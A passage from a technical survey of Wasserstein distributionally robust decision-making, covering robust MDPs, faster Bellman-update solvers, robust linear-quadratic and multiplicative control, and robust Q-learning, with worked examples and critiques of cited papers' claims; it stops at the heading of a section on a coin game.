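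The theorem has several assumptions, and Yang's model meets them with small adjustments.

The ambiguity must be independent across states, which holds in Yang's model because each temperature has its own ball. This independence is less realistic in a house, where an open window changes the transitions at every temperature together.

The parameters must be redrawn in every period, and the agent must not see them. Yang allows a new draw each time the process visits a state, and the agent's recorded history contains no drawn parameters. But a user's preferences usually last longer than five minutes. If one matrix applied for the whole hour, the agent could learn about it from the first few temperatures, and the mean would no longer be enough. Grand-Clément notes that this version of the problem is intractable in general, even if the agent knows the distribution and only two matrices are possible.

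The adversary must not see the current action. The Bellman equation satisfies this condition, although Yang's formal definition of the game does not.

The set of means must be convex and compact. It is always convex, because a mixture of two distributions in the ball is also in the ball. It is compact if the set of possible parameters is closed and bounded.

Two differences in the set-up remain. The notes treat an infinite horizon, but they also cover finite horizons if the same temperature at two stages counts as two different states. The theorem concerns random transitions with known rewards, while Yang's rewards are random too. The argument extends to random rewards because $H_\pi$ is linear in $P$ and $r$ together, so only their means matter. It would not extend if the reward depended on the next state, because the payoff would then contain products $r(a,s')P(s'\mid a)$, whose means depend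 on how rewards and transitions vary together.

The air-conditioning problem is therefore an ordinary robust Markov decision process. With $N$ samples and a convex parameter set, its ambiguity set at each state consists of the averages $\frac1N\sum_i x_i$ for which the average transport cost $\frac1N\sum_i d(x_i,\hat x_i)^p$ is at most $\rho$.

If $d$ comes from a norm, the spread of the samples affects this set only when shifting them all by the same vector would push some probability below 0 or above 1. By Jensen's inequality, the average cannot move further than $\varepsilon$ from the sample mean, and such a shift reaches any point within that distance if every shifted sample still consists of valid probabilities. Suppose two samples of a success probability are both 0.5, with $p=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$. The lowest mean in the ball is then 0.2. If the samples are 0.1 and 0.9 instead,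 the first can fall by only 0.1, and the lowest mean is about 0.24.

Yang motivates the distributional model by arguing that robust planning is often too conservative because it ignores information about how likely the parameters are. The reduction limits this argument, because a distributional model is less conservative only if its set of means is smaller than the ambiguity set the agent would otherwise have used, and a robust agent could use that smaller set directly.

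### Faster solvers

Yang's formulas make each update finite, but a general-purpose solver still has to handle $N$ copies of the transition probabilities for every action. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Kroer, 2020) estimates that the computation needed to solve the whole problem with such a solver grows like $N^{3.5}A^{3.5}S^{4.5}\log^2(1/\delta)$, for $S$ states, $A$ actions and accuracy $\delta$. The paper assumes known rewards and minimises cost, so the agent's maximum becomes a minimum.

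Their method replaces exact updates with many small steps that each take little computation. In each step, the agent adjusts $\pi$ slightly to improve the payoff, and the adversary adjusts the $N$ sampled matrices to reduce it. The method then projects the matrices back onto the set of valid probabilities whose average transport cost is within the budget. A Lagrange multiplier on the budget splits this projection into $N$ separate ones, and bisection finds the multiplier. Only the mean of the matrices affects the payoff, but the method keeps all $N$ because many combinations of matrices have the same mean and projecting directly onto the set of means is harder.

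The algorithm performs $k^2$ such steps in its $k$-th round, updates the value function once, and starts the next round from the last policy and matrices. Weighted averages over all rounds converge to a solution. For the Euclidean distance, the total computation grows like $NA^{2.5}S^{3.5}\log S\,\log(1/\delta)\,\delta^{-1.5}$. This is better than the general solver by a factor of about $N^{2.5}AS$, but the dependence on accuracy is worse, since ten times the accuracy takes more than 30 times the computation.

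Grand-Clément and Kroer tested the method on machine replacement, forest management and random decision problems, with a discount factor of 0.8. On random problems with 30 states and 30 actions, the average time rose from 1.6 seconds with 5 samples to 120.2 seconds with 70. This 75-fold rise for 14 times as many samples is more than proportional, although they describe the growth as linear in $N$. The method still scaled better than the variants of value iteration that used a general solver. Those variants' times also grew almost linearly in $N$, much more slowly than the theoretical bound, perhaps because the solver exploited the structure of the problem.

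*Fast Bellman Updates for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDPs* (Yu, Dai and colleagues, 2023) shows how to compute each update almost exactly without a general solver. The objective is to maximise rewards, which are again known. The transport cost is the $q$-th power of the $L_q$ norm, which is a sum over actions, so the update separates into one problem per action.

The method tests a candidate value $v$ by computing, for each action, the lowest transport cost that brings the action's average payoff down to $v$. If these costs add up to no more than the budget, the adversary can lower every action's average payoff to $v$, so the true value is at most $v$. Otherwise, the true value is higher. Bisection then narrows the interval containing the true value. In the example with two success probabilities of 0.8 and a budget of 0.2, bringing both actions down to 0.7 requires a transport cost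 of 0.1 each. The total equals the budget, so the value is 0.7, as before.

A second bisection, over a multiplier $\alpha_a$ on the payoff constraint, computes the transport cost for each action $a$. The multiplier again allows each sample to be handled separately. At the optimum, $\alpha_a=\pi(a)/\lambda$, so the multipliers also give the agent's policy. In the example, both multipliers equal 1, which corresponds to $\pi=(½,½)$ and $\lambda=½$.

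For one sample and one action, the remaining problem takes on the order of $S\log S$ operations. With $q=1$ the solution moves probability from the states with the highest payoffs to the one with the lowest, and with $q=2$ it is a projection onto the set of probability vectors. Updating one state with $q=2$ therefore takes about $NAS\log S$ operations, multiplied by the number of steps in each of the two bisections. With $q=\infty$ there is no shared budget, and each probability can change by at most the radius. The update then needs neither bisection, and a single action is optimal.

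Yu and colleagues timed one Bellman update on random problems with equal numbers of samples, states and actions. They compared their method with the commercial solver Gurobi and with the third iteration of the first-order method, whose later iterations take longer.

| Norm | Samples, states and actions (each) | Yu and colleagues | Gurobi | Grand-Clément and Kroer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q=1$ | 40 | 0.51 s | 22.6 s | 29.2 s |
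| $q=2$ | 50 | 7.4 s | 5.2 s | 9.2 s |
| $q=2$ | 80 | 24.6 s | 44.3 s | 31.1 s |
| $q=\infty$ | 40 | 0.0008 s | 0.065 s | 0.37 s |

Yu and colleagues describe their algorithms as several orders of magnitude faster than existing methods. Some of the results for $q=\infty$ fit that description, but for $q=2$ the speedup is less than twofold, and Gurobi is faster at size 50. The pattern is similar for complete value iteration. With $q=1$ and size 30, their method took 116 seconds and Gurobi took 1,968. With $q=2$ and size 60, their method took 7,224 seconds and Gurobi took 7,949.

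Neither solver handles Yang's uncertain rewards without an extra step. That step is simple when the transport cost is squared Euclidean and the rewards have no limits, because the worst reward for each sample then has a closed form. The air-conditioning problem, with 21 temperatures and two actions, is far smaller than these test problems, so a general solver may be adequate unless the agent has many samples.

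## Control systems driven by random disturbances

In many control problems, the agent knows how the system works but not what will disturb it. Tomorrow's level in a reservoir is today's level plus the inflow minus the release. The arithmetic is certain, and only the inflow is random. Yang (2018), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control*, treats systems of this kind, where the next state is a known function of the state, the action and a disturbance $w$:

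$$s'=f(s,a,w).$$

The disturbance in each period is drawn independently from the same unknown distribution, and the agent has observed $N$ draws, $\hat w_1,\dots,\hat w_N$. The Wasserstein ball here surrounds the distribution of the disturbance, whereas in the same author's air-conditioning letter it surrounds a distribution of transition matrices.

### One ball for every state and action

The nominal law $\hat\mu$ gives weight $1/N$ to each of the $N$ observed disturbances, and the ball contains every law $\mu$ with $W_p(\hat\mu,\mu)\le\varepsilon$. Each observation gives information about every state and action. For example, fifty days of inflow data apply whether the reservoir is full or empty, whereas a separate ball for each state-action pair would need separate data.

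The function $f$ maps the ball of disturbance laws to a set of next-state laws. If the disturbance can take any value and is added to the next state, this set is a Wasserstein ball of the same radius around the nominal next-state law, because moving the disturbance by one unit moves the next state by one unit. In other systems, the size of the set can depend on the action. An investor who puts an amount $a$ into an asset with random return $w$ receives $aw$, so an error of 0.02 in the return changes the investor's wealth by $0.02a$. An investor who holds only cash therefore faces no ambiguity, whereas a ball of fixed radius around the law of next period's wealth would give that investor as much ambiguity as any other.

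Yang lets the adversary choose a new law in every period, after seeing the state and the action. This adversary is stronger than necessary, since the true law never changes, but this freedom makes the ambiguity set rectangular. Because the adversary sees the action, the agent gains nothing by randomising. Under conditions that include compact action sets, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal.

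### The dual Bellman equation

Yang minimises cost, so inf and sup trade places. Let $\ell(s,a)$ be the cost of one period and $V(s)$ the lowest worst-case discounted cost from state $s$. The robust Bellman equation is

$$V(s)=\inf_a\ \sup_{\mu:\ W_p(\hat\mu,\mu)\le\varepsilon}\Big\{\ell(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mu}\big[V(f(s,a,w))\big]\Big\}.$$

For a fixed state and action, $-\gamma V(f(s,a,w))$ is a payoff that depends on $w$ alone. Applying the dual identity to this payoff, with disturbances in place of next states, and changing the sign of both sides gives

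$$V(s)=\inf_{a,\ \lambda\ge0}\Big\{\ell(s,a)+\lambda\rho+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sup_w\big[\gamma V(f(s,a,w))-\lambda\,d(w,\hat w_i)^p\big]\Big\},\qquad\rho=\varepsilon^p.$$

To obtain a form for solvers, Yang replaces the $N$ suprema with numbers $t_1,\dots,t_N$. The agent minimises $\ell(s,a)+\lambda\rho+\frac1N\sum_i t_i$ subject to

$$\gamma V(f(s,a,w))-\lambda\,d(w,\hat w_i)^p\le t_i\qquad\text{for every }w\text{ and every }i.$$

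The unknowns are now the action and $N+1$ numbers, but each sample has one constraint for every possible disturbance. One remedy is to keep only the constraints for disturbances on a grid. The computed cost can then be too low, because the worst disturbance may lie between grid points.

For a fixed policy, finding the worst case is a finite maximisation over the points to which the samples move. If a worst-case distribution exists, at most one sample has to be split between points, as in the three-state problem.

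Repeated updates converge because the robust Bellman operator, like the ordinary one, is a contraction. Taking the worst law and then the best action never increases the largest difference between two guesses for $V$, and discounting multiplies that difference by $\gamma$. For unbounded costs, Yang measures errors relative to a weight $\xi(s)\ge1$ that may grow with the state. Yang requires the expected weight one period later to be at most $b\,\xi(s)$ for every action and every law in the ball, with $\gamma b<1$. The contraction factor is then $\gamma b$.

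Yang also bounds the number of updates needed. If period costs lie between $-1$ and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, then 93 updates starting from $V=0$ give a policy whose worst-case cost is within 0.01 of the best. Each update still must cover every state, usually on a grid.

### From a radius to a guarantee

If the ball contains the true law $\mu^*$, the robust cost $V(s)$ is an upper bound on the robust policy's cost on new disturbances from every state $s$. To prove this, let $T$ be the robust Bellman operator, and let $T^*$ be the operator that evaluates one period of the robust policy under $\mu^*$. Since $T$ takes the worst case over all laws in the ball, including $\mu^*$, we have $T^*V\le TV=V$. The operator $T^*$ preserves inequalities, so applying it repeatedly gives $(T^*)^nV\le V$ for every $n\ge 1$. The left-hand side converges to the policy's true cost as $n\to\infty$, which proves the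 bound.

What remains is the probability that the ball contains $\mu^*$. A measure-concentration inequality limits the chance that a sample misrepresents its law by more than a given distance. For $p=1$, disturbances in $m\ge3$ dimensions with sufficiently light tails, and radii up to 1, it has the form

$$\Pr\big\{W_1(\mu^*,\hat\mu)\ge\varepsilon\big\}\ \le\ c_1e^{-c_2N\varepsilon^m},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the dimension and the tails. Setting the right-hand side to $\beta$ and solving for the radius gives

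$$\varepsilon=\Big(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2N}\Big)^{1/m}.$$

With this radius, the robust cost is a valid upper bound with probability at least $1-\beta$. The exponent depends on the dimension of the disturbance, which may be much smaller than that of the state. In one dimension the exponent is ½, so halving the radius takes four times as much data. In ten dimensions it takes 1,024 times as much.

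The same law $\mu^*$ governs every period, so one ball containing it covers them all, and the confidence level does not depend on the number of periods. Kim and Yang (2021), in *Distributional Robustness in Minimax Linear Quadratic Control with Wasserstein Distance*, also allow the law to change from stage to stage, with a separate sample for each. All $T$ balls must then contain their laws simultaneously, so each may miss its law with a probability of only about $\beta/T$, and the radius has to grow slowly with the horizon.

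Yang's radius formulas are safe for $p=1$ but not for $p=2$. Yang states the concentration inequality for $W_p$, but it applies to the transport cost $W_p^p$, as Kim and Yang correctly state for $p=2$. Yang's formula for $p=2$ therefore gives the square of Kim and Yang's radius, so it is too small whenever their radius is below 1. With disturbances in fewer than four dimensions, the correct radius shrinks like $N^{-1/4}$, while Yang's shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$.

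The constants in such inequalities are usually too conservative for practice, and Yang suggests choosing the radius by bootstrapping or cross-validation. In cross-validation, the agent uses part of the data to compute a policy for each of several radii, then compares the policies' costs on the rest.

Yang tests the method on an investor who divides wealth among consumption, a riskless asset that multiplies money by 1.02 each period, and a risky asset whose return factor is normal with mean 1.08 and standard deviation 0.1. The utility of consuming $c$ is $c-0.25c^2$, the discount factor is 0.9, and the Wasserstein ball uses $p=1$. With ten observed returns, the robust policy's cost on new data (the negative of expected utility) is 8% lower than that of a policy optimized for the empirical distribution. The difference shrinks as the sample grows.

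This comparison favors the robust policy because Yang uses the radius that performs best on new data, which a real investor could not observe. For 20 samples, that radius is 0.02, and larger balls make the investor too cautious. The average $W_1$ distance between the empirical distribution of 20 such returns and their true distribution is about 0.03, so a ball of radius 0.02 will often not contain the true distribution. The guarantee holds when the ball contains the true distribution, but the policy can perform well even when it does not.

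### Quadratic costs

When costs are quadratic, the inner search has a closed form. Let the next state be a number $x$ with cost $Px^2$, where $P>0$ is a constant, and let $u$ be the next state under the nominal law. The disturbance adds to the state, so moving $u$ to $x$ has transport cost $(x-u)^2$. For a fixed multiplier, the penalised worst case from $u$ is

$$\sup_x\big\{Px^2-\lambda(x-u)^2\big\}.$$

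If $\lambda<P$, the cost grows faster than the penalty and the supremum is infinite. At $\lambda=P$ it is also infinite unless $u=0$. If $\lambda>P$, the expression is concave in $x$. Its maximum is at $x=\lambda u/(\lambda-P)$, where it equals

$$\frac{\lambda P\,u^2}{\lambda-P}.$$

The dual for a 2-Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ averages this over the nominal law, adds $\lambda\varepsilon^2$ and minimises over $\lambda$. Since $\lambda P/(\lambda-P)=P+P^2/(\lambda-P)$, the quantity to minimise is

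$$P\,\mathbb{E}[u^2]+P\varepsilon^2+(\lambda-P)\,\varepsilon^2+\frac{P^2\,\mathbb{E}[u^2]}{\lambda-P}.$$

Only the last two terms depend on $\lambda$. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at $\lambda=P\big(1+\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[u^2]}/\varepsilon\big)$, and the worst-case cost is

$$P\Big(\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[u^2]}+\varepsilon\Big)^2.$$

With $P=1$, $\mathbb{E}[u^2]=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the nominal cost is 4, the best multiplier is $\lambda=5$ and the worst-case cost is 6.25. Under the worst law at this multiplier, each nominal state $u$ moves to $1.25u$, which gives the same expected cost, $1.25^2\times4=6.25$. The average squared length of the moves is $0.25^2\times4=0.25$, which equals the budget $\varepsilon^2$.

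### A penalty set in advance

The formula for a fixed radius works for only one period. Expanding the square gives a term $2P\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[u^2]}$, which is not quadratic in the current state. One period earlier, the cost of the next state is no longer $Px^2$, so the formula does not apply. If $\lambda$ is fixed instead, the penalised cost is a constant times $\mathbb{E}[u^2]$, and every value function remains quadratic.

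Yang and, in more detail, Kim and Yang therefore drop the ball and charge the adversary $\lambda W_2(\hat\mu,\mu)^2$ in each period, with one $\lambda$ for the whole problem. Take the one-dimensional system $s'=As+Ba+w$ with period cost $Qs^2+Ra^2$, no discounting and samples that average zero. If the cost of the next state is $P_{t+1}x^2$ plus a constant, the adversary raises its coefficient to $\lambda P_{t+1}/(\lambda-P_{t+1})$, whose reciprocal is $1/P_{t+1}-1/\lambda$. Minimising over $a$ then gives

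$$P_t=Q+\frac{A^2}{1/P_{t+1}+B^2/R-1/\lambda}.$$

This is a Riccati equation, a backward recursion for the coefficients of a quadratic value function. Without the term $1/\lambda$, it is the standard equation for a known disturbance law. The ratio $B^2/R$ measures how much the agent can achieve per unit of control cost, and the adversary in effect subtracts $1/\lambda$ from it. For vectors, with $\Xi w$ as the disturbance's effect on the state, Kim and Yang's equation has the same structure. When $P_{t+1}$ is invertible, it is equivalent to

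$$P_t=Q+A^\top\Big(P_{t+1}^{-1}+BR^{-1}B^\top-\tfrac1\lambda\,\Xi\Xi^\top\Big)^{-1}A.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ must exceed the largest eigenvalue of $\Xi^\top P_t\Xi$ at every stage after the first. Lowering $\lambda$ also raises $P_t$, so the standard solution does not give the threshold, but a binary search finds it.

Suppose $A=B=Q=R=1$ and the horizon is long. The threshold is then $\lambda=2$. With a known law, $P_t$ settles at about 1.618 and the best action is $-0.618s$. At $\lambda=5$, $P_t$ settles at about 1.725 and the action is $-0.725s$, so the robust agent pushes the state back harder.

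For a given $\lambda$, the spread of the samples does not affect these actions. It adds a constant to the cost, and in Kim and Yang's general solution the samples affect the policy only through their mean. If the mean is zero, the feedback rule is the same as in $H_\infty$ control, an older method in which an adversary picks the disturbance itself and is penalized by $\lambda$ times its squared size. Anyone who already runs an $H_\infty$ controller can therefore use observed disturbances to bound its expected cost without changing the controller.

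With the closed form, the agent no longer sets the radius. Under a fixed penalty, the worst law lies at distance $\frac{P_{t+1}}{\lambda-P_{t+1}}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[u^2]}$ from the nominal one. In the example with $\lambda=5$ and samples of variance 1, this implied radius is about 0.53 at $s=0$ and 1.54 at $s=10$. It also changes with time. If the final cost is $s^2$, the factor in front of the square root is 0.25 in the last period but 0.53 far from the end. The data are equally reliable in all these cases, so they don't justify the variation.

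The fixed penalty still gives a guarantee for a ball of fixed radius. By weak duality, the worst-case average cost per period of Kim and Yang's policy is at most $\lambda\varepsilon^2$ plus its optimal penalised cost. They choose $\lambda$ to minimise this bound. This is a convex problem in one variable, but the best $\lambda$ depends on the starting state. The bound would hold even against an adversary that had to meet the limit $\varepsilon^2$ only on average, and so could make larger perturbations in the periods where they do most damage. For example, suppose two unrelated periods have $P=1$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and nominal values of $\mathbb{E}[u^2]$ equal to 1 and 9. Separate multipliers of 3 and 7 give worst cases of 2.25 and 12.25, or 7.25 on average. The best single multiplier is about 5.5 and gives a bound of 7.49.

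Yang shows that choosing the best $\lambda$ for each state at each update recovers the fixed-radius problem exactly. But the value function is then no longer quadratic, so the agent needs a grid again.

The fixed penalty is therefore most attractive for large systems. Both papers use a model of the New England power grid with ten generators and 20 state variables, where random power injections push the generators' frequencies off target. In Yang's experiment, with ten samples and $\lambda=0.03$, the standard controller takes 41.8 seconds on average to bring the mean frequency deviation below 1% and keep it there, while the robust controller takes 16.7 seconds. For the slowest generator, the times are 73.5 and 25.0 seconds. Kim and Yang choose $\lambda$ for a radius of 0.5 and measure the time until the mean deviation stays below 3% of its initial size. This time averages 4.8 seconds for the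 standard controller and 3.1 seconds for theirs.

Both comparisons use the worst-case law that the robust controller was designed against, and Kim and Yang's radius is very large. Their disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.1 at each generator, or about 0.32 for all ten together, so the adversary can shift them by more than their typical size. In the same paper, Kim and Yang measure how often the true cost stays below the computed bound. This frequency rises sharply up to a radius of about 0.003 and then levels off. Because control energy also grows with the radius, they suggest 0.003 as a reasonable choice, which is less than a hundredth of the radius in the settling-time test. A ball of radius 0.003 is also far too small to contain the true law, which typically lies about 0.3 from the empirical distribution of ten samples in ten dimensions.

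For nonlinear systems, Hakobyan and Yang (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Differential Dynamic Programming with Wasserstein Distance*, keep the fixed penalty but apply the quadratic formulas locally, because the computation needed for exact dynamic programming grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Their algorithm starts from a guessed trajectory and approximates the dynamics and costs around it to second order. It then works backwards to find the best adjustments and the worst disturbances in closed form, runs the new policy forwards to improve the trajectory, and repeats. They prove that the worst-case total cost of any policy over $T$ periods is at most $\lambda T\varepsilon^2$ plus the policy's worst-case penalised cost. The algorithm only approximates the penalised cost, so it produces an estimate of this bound.

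### What more data buys

Yang's guarantee bounds the cost of the robust policy but does not imply that this cost approaches the optimal cost as data accumulate. Ramani proves that both the computed robust cost and the true cost of the robust policy converge to the optimal cost with probability one when costs are bounded, the costs and the dynamics are continuous, and the radius shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Boundedness and continuity rule out the payoffs for which convergence failed in the examples of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn.

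For a rate, Ramani also assumes that the costs and the dynamics are Lipschitz, with constants $L_\ell$ and $L_f$, and that $\gamma L_f<1$. Let $J^*$ be the optimal cost under the true law and $J(\hat\pi)$ the true cost of the robust policy. With the confidence that the concentration inequality gives for a $W_1$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$,

$$J(\hat\pi)-J^*\ \le\ V-J^*\ \le\ 2\varepsilon\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\frac{\ell_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{L_\ell}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L_f)},$$

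in every state, where $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest period cost. A large radius raises the confidence but weakens the bound. To come within $\delta$ of the optimum with probability $1-\beta$, the agent needs a radius of at most $\delta/(2\Delta)$ and enough data to justify it. For disturbances in $m\ge3$ dimensions whose tails are light enough (bounded disturbances qualify), this means

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\log(2c_1/\beta)}{c_2}\Big(\frac{2\Delta}{\delta}\Big)^m.$$

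These numbers quickly become very large. If $\ell_{\max}$, $L_\ell$ and $L_f$ all equal 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, then $\Delta=200$. Total costs range from 0 to 10, and coming within 1 of the optimum requires a radius of at most 0.0025. In three dimensions the last factor is then 64 million. The formula gives an upper bound on the data needed in the worst case, so it is of little use for planning an experiment.

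Ramani also bounds the loss when the agent collects samples in one environment, such as a simulator, and acts in another. If the two disturbance laws are a distance $D$ apart (in a metric that never exceeds $W_1$), the robust policy's excess cost in the new environment is at most $(2\varepsilon+D)\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. More data can shrink $\varepsilon$ but not $D$. In the example, $D=0.01$ alone contributes 20, twice the largest possible cost, so the bound is uninformative there.

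An agent that plans with the empirical law and no ball around it can also approach the optimum, but its computed cost is not a reliable upper bound on its true cost. Ramani constructs a small problem in which the true cost of the empirical policy is at most the computed cost with probability exactly ½ for every odd sample size. For even sample sizes, the probability is ¾ at $N=2$ and falls as the sample grows. A robust agent can achieve any desired confidence level by choosing the radius. Ramani assumes that the agent can solve the robust problem and leaves open how to do so on general spaces.

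### Growth that compounds

*Sampled-Data Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control of Multiplicative Systems* (Hsieh, 2026) studies systems whose state, such as an investor's wealth, is multiplied by a random growth factor in each period, so that $s'=s\,\Phi(a,w)$. The agent maximises the worst-case expected value of $U(\Phi)$, where $U$ is a concave utility such as the logarithm. The agent also chooses how long to hold each action $a$, because frequent trading costs money and infrequent trading lets the portfolio drift. Only actions that keep $\Phi$ above a fixed positive level for every possible disturbance $w$ are allowed, so the logarithm stays finite.

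This is a maximisation again, with payoff $r(a,w)=U(\Phi(a,w))$, and the usual dual is exact:

$$\inf_{\mu:\ W_p(\hat\mu,\mu)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_\mu[r(a,w)]=\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\rho+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\inf_w\big[r(a,w)+\lambda\|w-\hat w_i\|^p\big]\Big\}.$$

The difficulty is the search over $w$. Hsieh assumes that the payoff is concave in $w$, while the penalty is convex, so their sum can have many local minima. Hsieh rewrites the penalty as the largest of a family of linear functions. For $p=1$, it is the maximum of $z\cdot(w-\hat w_i)$ over all vectors $z$ of dual norm at most $\lambda$. The inner problem becomes

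$$\inf_w\ \sup_z\big\{r(a,w)+z\cdot(w-\hat w_i)\big\}.$$

With the order reversed, the expression is concave in $w$ for each $z$, so it takes its minimum at a corner of the set of possible disturbances. The agent then only has to check the corners. There may be many, since a box in $d$ dimensions has $2^d$, but a cutting-plane method can add them as needed.

The relaxed problem may not be exact because it reverses the order of the infimum and supremum. Sion's minimax theorem permits this exchange if the function is convex in the minimised variable and concave in the maximised one, along with some continuity and compactness. Here the function is linear in $z$, as the theorem allows, but concave in $w$, where the theorem requires convexity. In general, the supremum of the infimum is at most the infimum of the supremum. The relaxed problem therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case utility,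 so it can understate that utility but not overstate it. The bound is exact if the payoff is affine in the disturbance.

The bound can be loose even when there is no ambiguity. Suppose an investor puts everything into an asset with growth factor $1+w$, where $w$ lies between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, the utility is logarithmic and the only observed return is $w=0$. At zero radius the expected log growth is 0, but the relaxation gives $\frac12(\log0.5+\log1.5)\approx-0.144$, because it in effect replaces the curve $\log(1+w)$ with the straight line between its endpoints. With $p=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the worst-case distribution moves a fifth of the probability to $-0.5$, which gives an expected log growth of $-0.139$, while the relaxation gives $-0.254$.

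Hsieh bounds this gap by a quantity that grows with the curvature of the payoff and the width of the range of disturbances but does not depend on the radius. More data shrinks the ball but does not close the gap. The gap also depends on the action. Cash has a constant payoff and no gap, so the relaxation can favour cash over an investment whose exact worst case is better.

For $p=2$, some problems do not need the relaxation. Suppose the set of disturbances is convex and the gradient of the payoff has Lipschitz constant $L$ in the Euclidean norm. When $\lambda\ge L/2$, the penalty's upward curvature offsets any downward curvature in the payoff, so the minimisation over $w$ is convex. Restricting the dual to these multipliers still gives a valid lower bound, by weak duality. The bound is exact if the best multiplier is in this range, as it tends to be for small balls. In the quadratic problem,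 $L=2P$, so the threshold is $\lambda=P$.

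## Betting on coin tosses: learning robust values from samples

The methods so far work out the full worst-case expectation for a state and action before they change its value. Q-learning changes the value a little after each observed transition instead. It stores a number $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action, which estimates the discounted reward from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. When the agent takes $a$ in $s$ and arrives in $\hat s$, it replaces $Q(s,a)$ with

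$$Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r(s,a,\hat s)+\gamma\max_b Q(\hat s,b)-Q(s,a)\Big],$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks over time. The target $r(s,a,\hat s)+\gamma\max_bQ(\hat s,b)$ is random, but its average is the expectation in the Bellman equation, so the errors cancel over many visits. The agent never needs the transition probabilities, and for this reason Q-learning counts as a model-free method.

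A robust agent needs the average of the target under the worst distribution in the Wasserstein ball. It cannot sample from that distribution, which is unknown and changes whenever the Q-values change. The algorithm in *Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty* (Neufeld and Sester, 2022) instead samples from the nominal distribution and uses the dual to correct each sample.

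### One update, line by line

The state and action sets are finite, and each state-action pair has its own $p$-Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$, with budget $\rho=\varepsilon^p$. After choosing action $a$ in state $s$, the agent does the following.

1. It computes the payoff of every possible next state $y$ from the current Q-values, $h_t(y)=r(s,a,y)+\gamma\max_bQ_t(y,b)$.
2. It chooses the multiplier $\lambda_t$ that maximises $-\lambda\rho+\mathbb{E}_{\hat s\sim\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[\min_y(h_t(y)+\lambda c(\hat s,y))\big]$. (A maximiser exists because the state space is finite and the radius positive.)
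3. It draws a next state $\hat s$ from the nominal law and finds the penalised minimum there, $m_t=\min_y\,(h_t(y)+\lambda_tc(\hat s,y))$.
4. It replaces $Q_t(s,a)$ with $Q_t(s,a)+\alpha\,[\,m_t-\lambda_t\rho-Q_t(s,a)\,]$ and leaves all other entries alone.

In the three-state problem, with payoffs $(0,4,10)$, nominal law $(0.2,0.3,0.5)$ and budget 0.3, the best multiplier is 6. Drawing state 0, 1 or 2 then gives a target of $-1.8$, $2.2$ or $8.2$, respectively. The worst-case value is the average of these targets under the nominal law, $-0.36+0.66+4.1=4.4$.

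This works because the dual expression, for a fixed multiplier, is an ordinary average under the nominal law, and one draw gives an unbiased estimate of an average. The Kullback-Leibler dual lacks this property. For a ball of radius $\delta$ it is

$$\sup_{\tau\ge0}\big\{-\tau\delta-\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[e^{-h/\tau}]\big\},$$

with the expectation inside a logarithm. From a single draw the formula gives $h(\hat s)-\tau\delta$, which takes no account of any worse state. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Q-Learning*, therefore use a multi-level Monte Carlo estimator, which combines estimates from samples of different sizes to remove the bias. Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning*, improve this estimator and bound the expected number of draws it needs from a simulator.

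Unlike those methods, which need only a simulator, Neufeld and Sester's needs the nominal probabilities, because step 2 takes an expectation over all next states. Fitting the multiplier to the single draw instead would give each nominal state its own budget of 0.3, but the worst-case law can use more on some states than on others. In the three-state problem, the average target would then be 4.94, which is too high.

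Step 2 also makes the sampling in step 3 look redundant. The maximum found in step 2 is the exact worst-case value for the current payoffs, 4.4 in the example, and the agent could write it directly into the table. Sampling replaces this number with a noisy estimate. It would save work only if the agent kept an old multiplier for many steps. By weak duality, an out-of-date multiplier can make the average target too low but never too high. *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a Q-learning method for long-run average rewards that it describes as model-free. The uncertainty sets it covers include Wasserstein sets.

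### When the values converge

Neufeld and Sester prove that $Q_t(s,a)$ converges with probability one to the optimal robust value for every state and action if $0<\gamma<1$ and the learning rates at each state-action pair have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. A rate of $1/k$ at the $k$-th visit meets the conditions on the learning rates if the agent visits every pair infinitely often. This requires that the nominal process keeps returning to every state and that the agent keeps trying every action.

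The proof shows that the error $Q_t-Q^*$ converges to zero. The average target at a visited pair is the exact robust backup of $Q_t$, by the dual identity. That backup is a contraction, so the average target differs from $Q^*$ by at most $\gamma$ times the current largest error. The variance of the target grows no faster than the square of the error. Convergence then follows from a 1994 theorem by Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh for ordinary Q-learning.

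"With probability one" refers to the nominal law $\hat P$, so the samples must be drawn from $\hat P$. If the agent learns from a real system with a different law, the theorem no longer applies, because the multiplier still corresponds to $\hat P$ while the samples come from the real law. Each average target is then only a lower bound on the worst case over a ball around the real law.

The theorem also gives no convergence rate. *Robust Q-learning for mean-field control under Wasserstein uncertainty in common noise* (Laurière, Neufeld and Park, 2026) gives one for a related problem, in which a large population of cooperating agents faces shocks that hit all of them at once. The ball is centred on the reference law of the common shock, and the same dual reduces the worst case to an average under that law. Because the state is the distribution of the whole population, they round it to a finite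 grid. They bound the number of iterations sufficient for a given accuracy and confidence, up to the error from the grid. For continuous states in general, a parametrised function has to replace the table, as in *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity*.

### The coin game

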